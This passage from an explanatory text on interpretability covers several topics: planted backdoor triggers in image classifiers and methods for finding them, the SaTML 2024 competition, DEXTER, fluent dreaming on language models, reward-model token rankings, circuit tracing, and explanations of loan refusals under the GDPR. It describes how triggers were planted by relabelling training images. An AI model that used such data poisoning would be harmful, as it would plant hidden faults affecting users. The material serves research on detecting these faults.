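| A style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin turns any photograph into ice cream | 82% to 100% | None |
| A natural object in the photograph | A fork turns any photograph into a cicada | 31% to 43% | All four |

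Half of the patch and style faults occurred only when an image had a particular combination of features. For example, a strawberry patch made the network classify a red wolf as a goose, but didn't affect images of other classes. To teach the network this fault, the researchers paired each relabelled wolf image with an image of another class that had a strawberry patch but kept its correct label.

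The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would show little sign of the faults. However, the argument about missing data doesn't fully apply to the natural-object faults, because forks also appear in ordinary photographs. For each of these faults, the researchers relabelled about one training image in 1,500. If forks are equally common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 contain one, and the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked through all the photographs labelled as cicadas could notice the forks without any interpretability tool.

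### Attribution with the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues gave attribution methods an easier task than finding an unknown trigger. They tested 16 of them on two networks, using 100 photographs that already contained a patch trigger, and measured the correlation between each heat map and the true position of the patch. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without running the network.

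Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the score, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

This is a poor result, but the measure is strict. The patch covers about 8% of the photograph. If a network recognised the smiley by its eyes and mouth, and a heat map marked only those, covering a quarter of the patch, every marked pixel would be part of the trigger, but the correlation between the map and the patch would be only 0.48. Nobody tested whether people could find the trigger with these maps. People may not need a heat map if they see a smiley in every photograph that the network calls a bullfrog.

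### Searching for the trigger

The researchers then tested nine synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own, without giving them any images that contained the triggers. Each method produced 100 pictures per fault, and the researchers kept the ten that best met its objective. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 saw the pictures from each method, and the remaining 100 saw the pictures from all nine.

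With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If they guessed among all eight options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 42% of the time. Seeing the pictures from all nine methods gave the best results, but not by a significant margin.

Some synthesis methods failed almost completely, so synthesis alone wasn't enough to reveal the faults. Feature visualisations that used the Fourier representation gave no convincing sign of working. Visualisations of inner units that strongly affected the target class helped less than visualisations of the class itself, probably because many of those units had little to do with the trigger.

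Robust feature-level adversaries were among the most successful methods. They are made by searching for a patch that causes the network to predict the target class when the patch is pasted onto many different photographs. A generator network produces the patch, so it tends to look like something recognisable. Because the rest of each test image is real, the patch shows what could be added to an ordinary photograph to cause the mistake. This makes it closer to a counterfactual than to an image of the class optimised from noise.

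Another successful method, SNAFUE, ends with entirely real material:

1. Synthesise ten patches that cause the mistake.
2. Run them and 265,457 patches from real images through the network.
3. Keep the 300 real patches whose activations are most similar to those of the synthesised ones, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class.
4. Paste these onto real photographs and keep the ten that most increase the probability of the target class.

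In a ResNet-18, SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. Pasting a picture of a cat onto a photograph of an envelope could make the network label it a carton, and a picture of a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle a tricycle. The researchers tried 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confused, and for 963 of them the best real patch succeeded on at least half of the photographs. The method did much worse with unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 succeeded that often.

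These faults complicate the argument about missing data because existing collections contain both cats and envelopes but may not contain them together. An explanation can therefore reveal an unseen fault using real material if someone combines that material in new ways.

### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited other teams to beat the 49% record. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the winner would receive $4,000, with a further $1,000 for finding each of four natural-object faults known only to the organisers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of robust feature-level adversaries.

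The secret triggers were a spoon (which the network took for a lawn mower), a carrot (drum), a chair (coho salmon) and a potted plant (punching bag). Five teams made guesses:

| Method | Triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2, from Yun's team | 4 of 4 | None |
| TextCAVs, from Nicolson | 4 of 4 | None |
| FEUD, from Moore's team | 3 of 4 | Basket for carrot |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
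| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 | Barrel for carrot, white dog for chair, boxing gloves for potted plant |

These results are better evidence than the multiple-choice tests because the teams had no list of options. However, the teams knew which classes were affected, and both teams with perfect scores used a second network without the planted faults. A developer looking for unknown faults usually has no such network. TextCAVs measures how sensitive each network is to thousands of words and lists the words to which the faulty network is more sensitive. RFLA-Gen2 compares which classes the two networks confuse.

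Some of the wrong guesses may still describe the network correctly. For example, boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so they could easily raise the punching bag class's score even though they weren't the planted trigger.

Prototype Generation had the same problem. Tagade and Rumbelow originally maximised the score for a class, but found that this tended to hide subtle features, such as triggers, behind stronger ones learned in ordinary training. For the competition, they changed the objective and rewarded differences between the pictures. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalise patches that resemble the target class.

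A variant of the toy model shows how a synthesised exemplar can miss a fault. Suppose the score is max(x1, 0.9·x2), the answer is yes above 0.8, and x2 again never exceeds 0.3 in the data. A high x2 can produce a yes, but no sample shows this. The highest possible score comes from x1, so the best synthesised exemplar doesn't reveal the role of x2 either. About 45% of searches from random starting points would end at x2 = 1, with a score of 0.9, but a user who kept only the best result would discard them.

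Nobody has found the style faults, although their triggers work at least 82% of the time. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may not be able to show a style clearly, or that people can't recognise one from the pictures. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the network learns an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong class.

### The academic gown and the mortarboard

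Tagade and Rumbelow used synthesised exemplars to look for faults that nobody had planted. The exemplar they made from a ResNet-18 for an academic gown prominently showed a light-skinned face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people, and collected photographs from the internet to check. They report using 50 images of each group, similar in quality, setting and size.

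The network recognised the gown in 72.5% of the photographs of lighter-skinned people and 60% of those of darker-skinned people. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with 50 images in each group, its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points, so there may be no gap, or one in the opposite direction. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12.5 points would require about 220 images in each group.

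The reported figures also don't fit the description of the test, because 72.5% of 50 images is 36.25 images. The percentages would fit 29 and 24 correct answers out of 40, in which case the interval would be slightly wider, from −8 to +33.

Inspection of ImageNet's training images showed that lighter-skinned people were over-represented, so the synthesised prototype reflected a real imbalance. But a few random training photographs of gowns would probably have suggested the same imbalance. The prototype was most useful to someone who had the network but not its training data.

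The mortarboard result is stronger. The mortarboard prototype showed a much fainter face than the gown prototype, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was visible. They kept gowns out of all the photographs with faces.

| Photographs of mortarboards | Correct | Average probability of mortarboard | Average probability of gown |
|---|---|---|---|
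| Without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| With a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The number of photographs isn't reported. If each group had 50, the interval for the gap in accuracy would run from about 7 to 36 points, which excludes zero. The rise in the probability of a gown also matches the predicted mistake. This match doesn't prove that the face caused the mistake, because photographs of people wearing mortarboards also differ in other ways, such as the size of the hat in the picture. Covering the face in the same photographs would be a better test.

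### DEXTER

*DEXTER* (from Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues) automates the step from synthesised pictures to a written hypothesis. Its search chooses words instead of pixels:

1. Start with a sentence such as "a picture of a ___", with one or more blanks.
2. Have BERT, a language model, fill in the blanks. An additional list of numbers at the start of its input steers its choice of words.
3. Give the sentence to Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images.
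4. Run the picture through the classifier and calculate how to change the steering numbers to raise the probability of the class.
5. Repeat this for between 1,000 and 5,000 steps. The steering numbers are the only thing that changes, while BERT, Stable Diffusion and the classifier stay fixed.
6. Collect 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, and have a language model write a caption for each.
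7. Have a language model read the captions, describe the pattern and judge whether the classifier is biased.

The signal from the classifier becomes very weak by the time it has passed back through the image generator and BERT. DEXTER therefore also remembers, for each blank, the word that has worked best so far on average, and trains the steering numbers to make BERT predict it. For a class c, the quantity to minimise is

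−log p(c) − Σ log q(wᵢ)

where p(c) is the classifier's probability for the class and q(wᵢ) is BERT's probability for the remembered word in blank i. With several blanks, the classifier assigned 75% of the final pictures to the right class when the search included the second term, and only 12% when it didn't.

One of the tests used Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier trained on it tends to rely on the background. DEXTER found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the waterbird class, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. None of these words names a bird, which is good evidence that the background alone drives the classifier's output. Another classifier detected blonde hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blonde people were men. Two of the four words DEXTER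 found for it were "woman" and "girl".

The researchers used these words to divide the real training images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. The table shows the accuracy on that group.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 90.5% |
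| Groups from keywords found in the real images | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Groups from human labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |

DEXTER's words were thus about as useful as keywords taken from the data. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the retraining method, which needed the real images and their labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also uses labelled real images, to find the features responsible for the bias, but doesn't retrain the network. Suppressing those features raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

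Both datasets contain some of the unusual cases, such as blonde men and waterbirds on land, so neither can test whether a method finds faults that the data miss. The results show that DEXTER can find a fault without access to the data, which is a different and probably easier task than finding a fault that no data illustrate.

### The study with 100 participants

To test the written reports, the researchers trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on data with equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and the other on data with more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older group. A hundred participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each report identified whether gender bias was present. The average rating was 4.0.

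The rating is high, but the researchers told participants in the question whether they had planted or removed the bias. The study therefore shows that people can find the bias in a report when they already know about it, but not that an auditor would discover it by reading one. For the biased classifier, the report on people in their twenties described the excess of men only as a "slight focus", after warning about skin tone and facial features, which the researchers hadn't manipulated.

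In another part of the study, participants compared a synthesised picture with a real photograph, in which the region important to a unit was marked in red, and chose what the two had in common. They found some similarity more often with DEXTER than with an earlier diffusion method. DEXTER's pictures more often matched the marked region in meaning or context, while the earlier method's more often matched it in shape, colour or texture.

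The researchers also checked whether the reports described features that the classifier used. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, they added the report's main details to the prompt "a picture of a [class]" and generated 100 images. The share that the classifier recognised rose from 65% to 81% on average. It rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three.

However, the largest gains may have a different explanation. The classifier recognised none of the pictures generated from the word "puck" alone, but 79% of those generated from a prompt that also mentioned ice hockey and players. The classifier may rely on the players, or Stable Diffusion may rarely draw a hockey puck unless the prompt mentions hockey. Testing the classifier on real photographs of a puck on a table would distinguish these possibilities, but the check used only generated images.

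### What "data-free" means

*DEXTER* describes its method as "fully data-free", meaning that the search doesn't use the classifier's training data or labels. This helps an auditor who has a company's model but not its data. But the method still relies on models trained on other people's data. The image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and BERT and the captioning model were trained on large datasets too.

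As a result, DEXTER can find only faults that involve features its generator can draw. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the model can't render legible text, may draw faces badly and struggles with arrangements such as a red cube on a blue sphere. DEXTER could miss a classifier's reliance on the exact wording of a source tag, or on one object being above another.

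DEXTER is also limited by its vocabulary, because it can fill its blanks only with words that both BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder recognise. A lake is easy to name, but few words describe the noise of one particular camera, so the search would have trouble expressing a fault that depends on that noise.

CompVis also warn that Stable Diffusion often treats white and western cultures as the default. When DEXTER reports too many light skin tones for the older age group, the cause could be the classifier, the generator or both. DEXTER's researchers tested for inherited bias by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and the final pictures activated the right class about as often as before. This shows that the starting word matters little, but every run used the same generator, so the test couldn't reveal the generator's own bias.

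Prototype Generation optimises pixels directly, so it can in principle produce a pattern that no generator has learned. Casper and colleagues think this may make it suitable for uncommon features. Using several methods with different priors is probably the best way to catch faults that any one of them would miss.

### From exemplar to test

None of these exemplars is strong evidence of a fault by itself, but they can suggest where to look. The results support the following procedure:

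1. Synthesise many exemplars of a class with more than one method. Include searches that penalise the ordinary features of the class, and keep the weaker results as well as the best one.
2. Turn anything unexpected into a prediction about real inputs, such as "the network will mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face is visible".
3. Choose a sample size large enough to detect the effect, and collect real inputs with and without the feature. If the existing data contain none, take new photographs.
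4. Add or remove the feature in the same photographs, and compare the model's outputs before and after.

Comparing two versions of the same photograph takes fewer images than comparing two groups. Suppose someone edited the skin tone in 50 photographs of people in gowns, and the edits made eight correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct. Accuracy would fall by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the two groups in the gown test. But if skin tone had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

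In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) automate the editing. A vision-language model lists features that might matter to a classifier, a diffusion model adds each one to real photographs, and the researchers measure how the classifier's score changes. They found that adding a collar made a classifier more likely to call an animal a dog, possibly because dogs wore collars more often than cats in the training images.

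The list of features can still omit the one that matters, and edits can change more than intended. When 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, the average was only about 3.2 out of 5. Also checking unedited photographs, such as cats with and without collars, would show whether the collar or something else in the edit caused the effect.

If a prediction fails, the user has wasted little more than some photographs. However, a model may have a fault that no exemplar suggests. In the 2023 tests, for example, the elephant-skin trigger worked every time, but none of the nine synthesis methods helped people identify it.

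## How can the preferences of language and reward models be shown?

Most of the synthesised exemplars so far were images, which a search can improve by changing each pixel slightly. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a score for each possible next token. A search can't change text gradually in the same way, because nothing lies between the tokens "cat" and "dog". It also can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

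### Searching between real words

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Embeddings can change gradually, so one approach is to optimise them and keep the result close to real tokens. Cooper and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, took this approach in 2023 to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. Cooper also publishes as Jessica Rumbelow, and worked on Prototype Generation under that name. Rumbelow describes the search as follows:

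1. Start from the centres of clusters of embeddings, or from points near the target output.
2. Change the embeddings along the gradient to raise the probability of the target.
3. Keep every embedding at length 1.
4. Penalise the distance from each embedding to the nearest real token.

A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is 2·x1·x2. Both tokens score 0. The best point of length 1 is halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71), and scores 1. But it isn't a token, and rounding it to either one brings the score back to 0. If the search subtracts a penalty of twice the distance to the nearest token, the halfway point falls to −0.53, and the tokens, which still score 0, become the best points.

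Cooper and Watkins also found anomalous tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail in ways nobody had documented. Many of them made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt, even at a setting where the answer should always be the same. One of these tokens is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which few people would have thought to test.

### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched only among real tokens. For a prompt t with n tokens, they maximise

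L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t≤i), tᵢ₊₁)

Here f(t) is the activation of a unit, or any other quantity of interest inside the model. H is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that a language model m gives to the next token in the prompt. If every token had a probability of 1/40, the average cross-entropy would be 3.7, which is typical of 12-token passages in the Pile, a large collection of text. Gibberish has a much higher cross-entropy. The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for fluency.

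The best value of λ differs between units, so the algorithm works on eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10:

1. Start with random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap of one token would help, and shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping a single token for one on the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each λ.
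5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except one, which helps the search to escape local maxima.

The search takes about 77,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the number of possible prompts. One test on Pythia-12B, an open language model, searched for prompts that would make "dog" the next token without containing "dog". One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". It is odd, but its cross-entropy of 4.5 is within the ordinary range. Prompts that favoured "dog" by a much larger margin were close to gibberish.

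Thompson and colleagues also ran 60 searches on a neuron that responds to "for example" and similar phrases. They found triggers that a dataset would rarely contain, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and the doubled phrase "ie for example". Prompts about as fluent as ordinary text activated the neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. However, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between searches, so a single search can easily miss the main pattern. At activations below 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts. The dreams therefore show its strongest responses rather than its usual ones, like the top sentences in the BERT illusion.

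The dreams' advantage over real text came partly from being less fluent. For random directions in the model's activation space, unrestricted dreams activated them more strongly than the best matches from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When the dreams were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, real text did slightly better.

The fluency term is a prior, and image searches without a prior mostly produced noise. For text, the case for a prior is weaker. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared search methods on 486 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma 2 2B. A simpler search without a fluency term got higher activations than Thompson and colleagues' 2024 method for 63% of the features, probably because it followed six separate prompts instead of variants of one. ADAPT, which builds several varied starting prompts token by token before swapping any tokens, did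 so for 79%.

Three raters then judged how clearly the prompts for each of 60 features showed that feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to the simpler search made no significant difference to the ratings, while prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer. But the raters also saw an explanation of each feature and real text that activated it, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. This is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt.

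### What a reward model does

A reward model reads a prompt together with an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. To train it, developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. The training usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these probabilities, so it makes sense to compare how two reward models rank answers, but not the rewards themselves.

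Developers then train a language model to give answers with high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(β·r) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose a language model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, the probability of B rises to 45%, but A remains more likely.

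### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search problem by fixing the prompt and allowing only one token as the answer. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed the reward for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Because the ranking includes every one-token answer, this method doesn't require choosing between real and synthesised answers.

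They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 of a public leaderboard. Even two models from the same developer gave very different rankings:

| Reward model | Among the highest rewards | Among the lowest rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma, 2 billion parameters | "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs, "blacks" |
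| Built on Llama, 3 billion parameters | "freedom", "love", "life", "connection", "imagination" | Fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

"Homosexuals" had the second-lowest reward in the whole vocabulary, below almost all the meaningless fragments. A low reward alone wouldn't be evidence of bias, since the word is a strange answer to the question, but one this low is much harder to explain without some bias. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. The developers' documentation is too poor to confirm this.

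EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, provided a comparison with people. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over more than 7,000 items, τ averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, they agreed on about 78% and 65% of pairs, respectively. Visitors ranked the item "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

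Part of the gap may exist because the visitors weren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. But these factors can't explain why the reward models differ from each other.

### Best, worst and common words

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". For "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", five models showed the opposite pattern. Many tokens got low rewards for both questions, and a few, such as "depends", got high rewards for both. Finding what a model ranks as the worst things therefore requires asking for them directly, rather than reading the lowest-ranked answers to "greatest".

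They suggest that reward models may be insensitive to differences among bad answers because human raters are asked only which answer is better, never which is worse. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it changed the question given to the reward models, not the one given to the raters.

Common words also tended to get higher rewards than rarer words with similar emotional value. This held in eight models for "worst", but in only two for "best".

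### Where the differences come from

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the rankings come from that language model. They used word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question. The lists cover two kinds of value, agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends").

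For positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The original language models showed the same difference in their token probabilities. To rule out other causes, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to mostly remove it, and both families still differed from models built on Qwen, a third language model. The words a reward model scores highest therefore depend partly on text unrelated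 to the preferences its developers collected.

### Does one word stand for a full reply?

The question asks for one word, so a one-token answer is a legitimate reply. But reward models are mainly used to score full replies, which also differ in accuracy, tone, length and reasoning. A word that is out of place as a bare answer can be suitable in a history lesson. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that asking for short answers makes this problem worse.

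A gradient-guided search like the one in fluent dreaming found longer answers that scored well with the smallest Gemma-based model. For the "greatest thing" question, the three-token answer "** LIFE." got a reward of 9.4, while the best single token got 4.6. Two asterisks mark bold type, so formatting may account for part of the increase. Longer results still included words such as "Love", and answers that called the question subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst".

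The 2026 study cites these results as preliminary evidence that the one-token findings extend to longer answers. This evidence is weak because it comes from one reward model and many of the answers are ungrammatical strings that a language model would hardly ever produce. Using 54 questions instead of three doesn't strengthen it, because that varies the question and not the length of the answer.

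A better test would take ordinary replies, change only the value they name, and check whether the rewards still rank the values in the same order. If replies about love and freedom got equal rewards whenever both gave good reasons, the preference for one word over the other would matter little in practice. Neither study trained language models with these reward models to see how the language models would reply. For now, the rankings are good evidence of what a reward model favours when someone asks for one word, but much weaker evidence of what it favours in conversation.

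### Tracing the computation for one prompt

A ranking of answers doesn't show how a network arrives at any of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that traces the computation behind one output for one prompt and draws it as an attribution graph:

1. Train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce what the language model's blocks of neurons compute. It uses up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active for each token.
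2. Run the language model on the prompt. Substitute the features for the blocks of neurons, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches exactly.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one token to another, at their values for this prompt. Do the same for the factors that rescale activations. Each feature's input is now a simple sum.
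4. Draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature t that it affects. The arrow's strength is aₛ · wₛₜ, the activation of s times the weight of the connection.
5. Remove the features and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand, then suppress each group in the original model to check that the output changes as expected.

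When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph would suggest, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the graph predicts such effects only roughly.

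The graph is specific to its prompt because the corrections and the frozen patterns hold only for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but can be far off elsewhere, a limitation that LIME shares.

A graph can also leave out the most interesting step for the prompt it explains. When Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the label "(B)", but not to why 1945 was correct. Attention patterns carried that part of the computation, and the method takes them as given. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which announced free software for making these graphs, Anthropic (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

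### Why a graph for all prompts is harder

Part of the connection between two features doesn't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight. In principle, a map of all the virtual weights would describe the model's computation for any input, without using any samples.

In practice, interference spoils the map. Millions of features share the same channels, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. To filter out such connections, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the features occur together:

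V · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over a dataset. Suppose feature t has an activation of 2 on half of all prompts, and feature s has an activation of 3 on exactly those prompts. If V is 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A feature that is never active together with t gets 0, even if its virtual weight is 5.

That result is right if the two features never occur in the same contexts, but wrong if the virtual weight is −5 and the other feature keeps t inactive. The filter therefore misses inhibition. It also makes the map depend on a dataset again, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticises as a limit on the map's reliability as a method based on weights alone.

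Features can also be too narrow to carry over from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. Virtual weights also leave out connections through attention.

The approach worked much better for addition. As with the one-token answers, there were few enough cases to cover them all. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active for at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5.

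### Combining many prompts

Several studies from 2026 instead look for what the computations for different prompts have in common. Many of them study circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that produce a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, using five language models. When the parts were large, such as whole blocks of neurons, about 89% of the parts in a typical circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, so these circuits reveal little about any particular task. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their task, but only about 4% of a typical one recurred.

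Even examples of one task may not share a mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. The circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on that item, but 27% of its performance on the eighth.

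Rai and colleagues also mixed arithmetic with a recall task and found one circuit that worked well for both. A circuit that works on a whole dataset can therefore combine several mechanisms. To separate the mechanisms, they cluster the examples by their attributions and find a circuit for each cluster, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heat maps for images of horses.

How to average matters too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) varies the wording of one fact and combines a feature's scores Φ over m prompts with a power mean:

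((1/m) Σ Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four differently worded prompts, while a second scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. An ordinary average gives both features 1. The first feature still gets 1 with ρ = ½ or ρ = 2, but the second gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. Setting ρ = ½ therefore highlights features that matter across the prompts, while ρ = 2 highlights those that matter strongly for any one of them.

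Some results are more encouraging. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), graphs for 100 prompts differed in detail, but the features that best predicted a concept such as toxicity appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports attention heads that produce the same output for a task whether the prompt contains instructions or examples.

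Language models can also group features, replacing manual work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found that an automatic pipeline recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. They then used it to label 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia. Automation makes it practical to compare many prompts, but the comparison will still miss any mechanism that none of the prompts trigger.

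Starting from the model's weights could avoid that gap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each weight does without first choosing a behaviour to explain, although it studies networks where most weights are zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also starts from the weights, breaking them into parts, but still traces how the parts interact on individual prompts. It notes that the interaction strengths measured on those prompts may not represent the interactions in general.

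## When is someone owed the reasons for their own case?

The difference between one case and the general pattern matters most when a model's output is a decision about a person. Someone who is denied a loan usually wants to know why, and an accurate account of how the lender's model generally works may not tell them.

In their 2017 paper on counterfactuals, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what would have to change to get a different one. A developer or regulator has other questions, such as how often the model refuses loans to people who would have repaid them, and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

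### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants with

score = min(20 × income, 60) − 30 × missed payments

where income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and an applicant needs 50 points to get the loan. Income can earn at most 60 points, which takes £30,000. Of 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses 300:

| Refused applicants | Number | Would a higher income alone have been enough? |
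|---|---|---|
| Income below £25,000, no missed payments | 270 | Yes |
| Income of £25,000 or more, one missed payment | 30 | No |

The statement "we refuse people because their income is too low" is true of 90% of refusals, but not of an applicant who earns £40,000 and has one missed payment. She scores 60 − 30 = 30, and a pay rise would not help because she already has the maximum points for income. Without the missed payment, she would score 60 and get the loan.

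If the lender gives her only the general statement, she may look for a better-paid job, apply again and fail again. She also has no reason to check the missed payment, which might belong to a previous tenant at her address.

The full formula would help her more than the general statement, because she could put her own figures into it. For a model this small, a complete generic explanation contains the reason for every case. But a real credit model may use hundreds of features, and few applicants could do the calculation even if they had the formula.

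A regulator, however, would learn little from even a perfect explanation of her refusal. The 30-point deduction is a mistake if people with one missed payment repay as reliably as everyone else, but checking this requires repayment records for many borrowers.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret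 the articles, but recitals don't create rights on their own.

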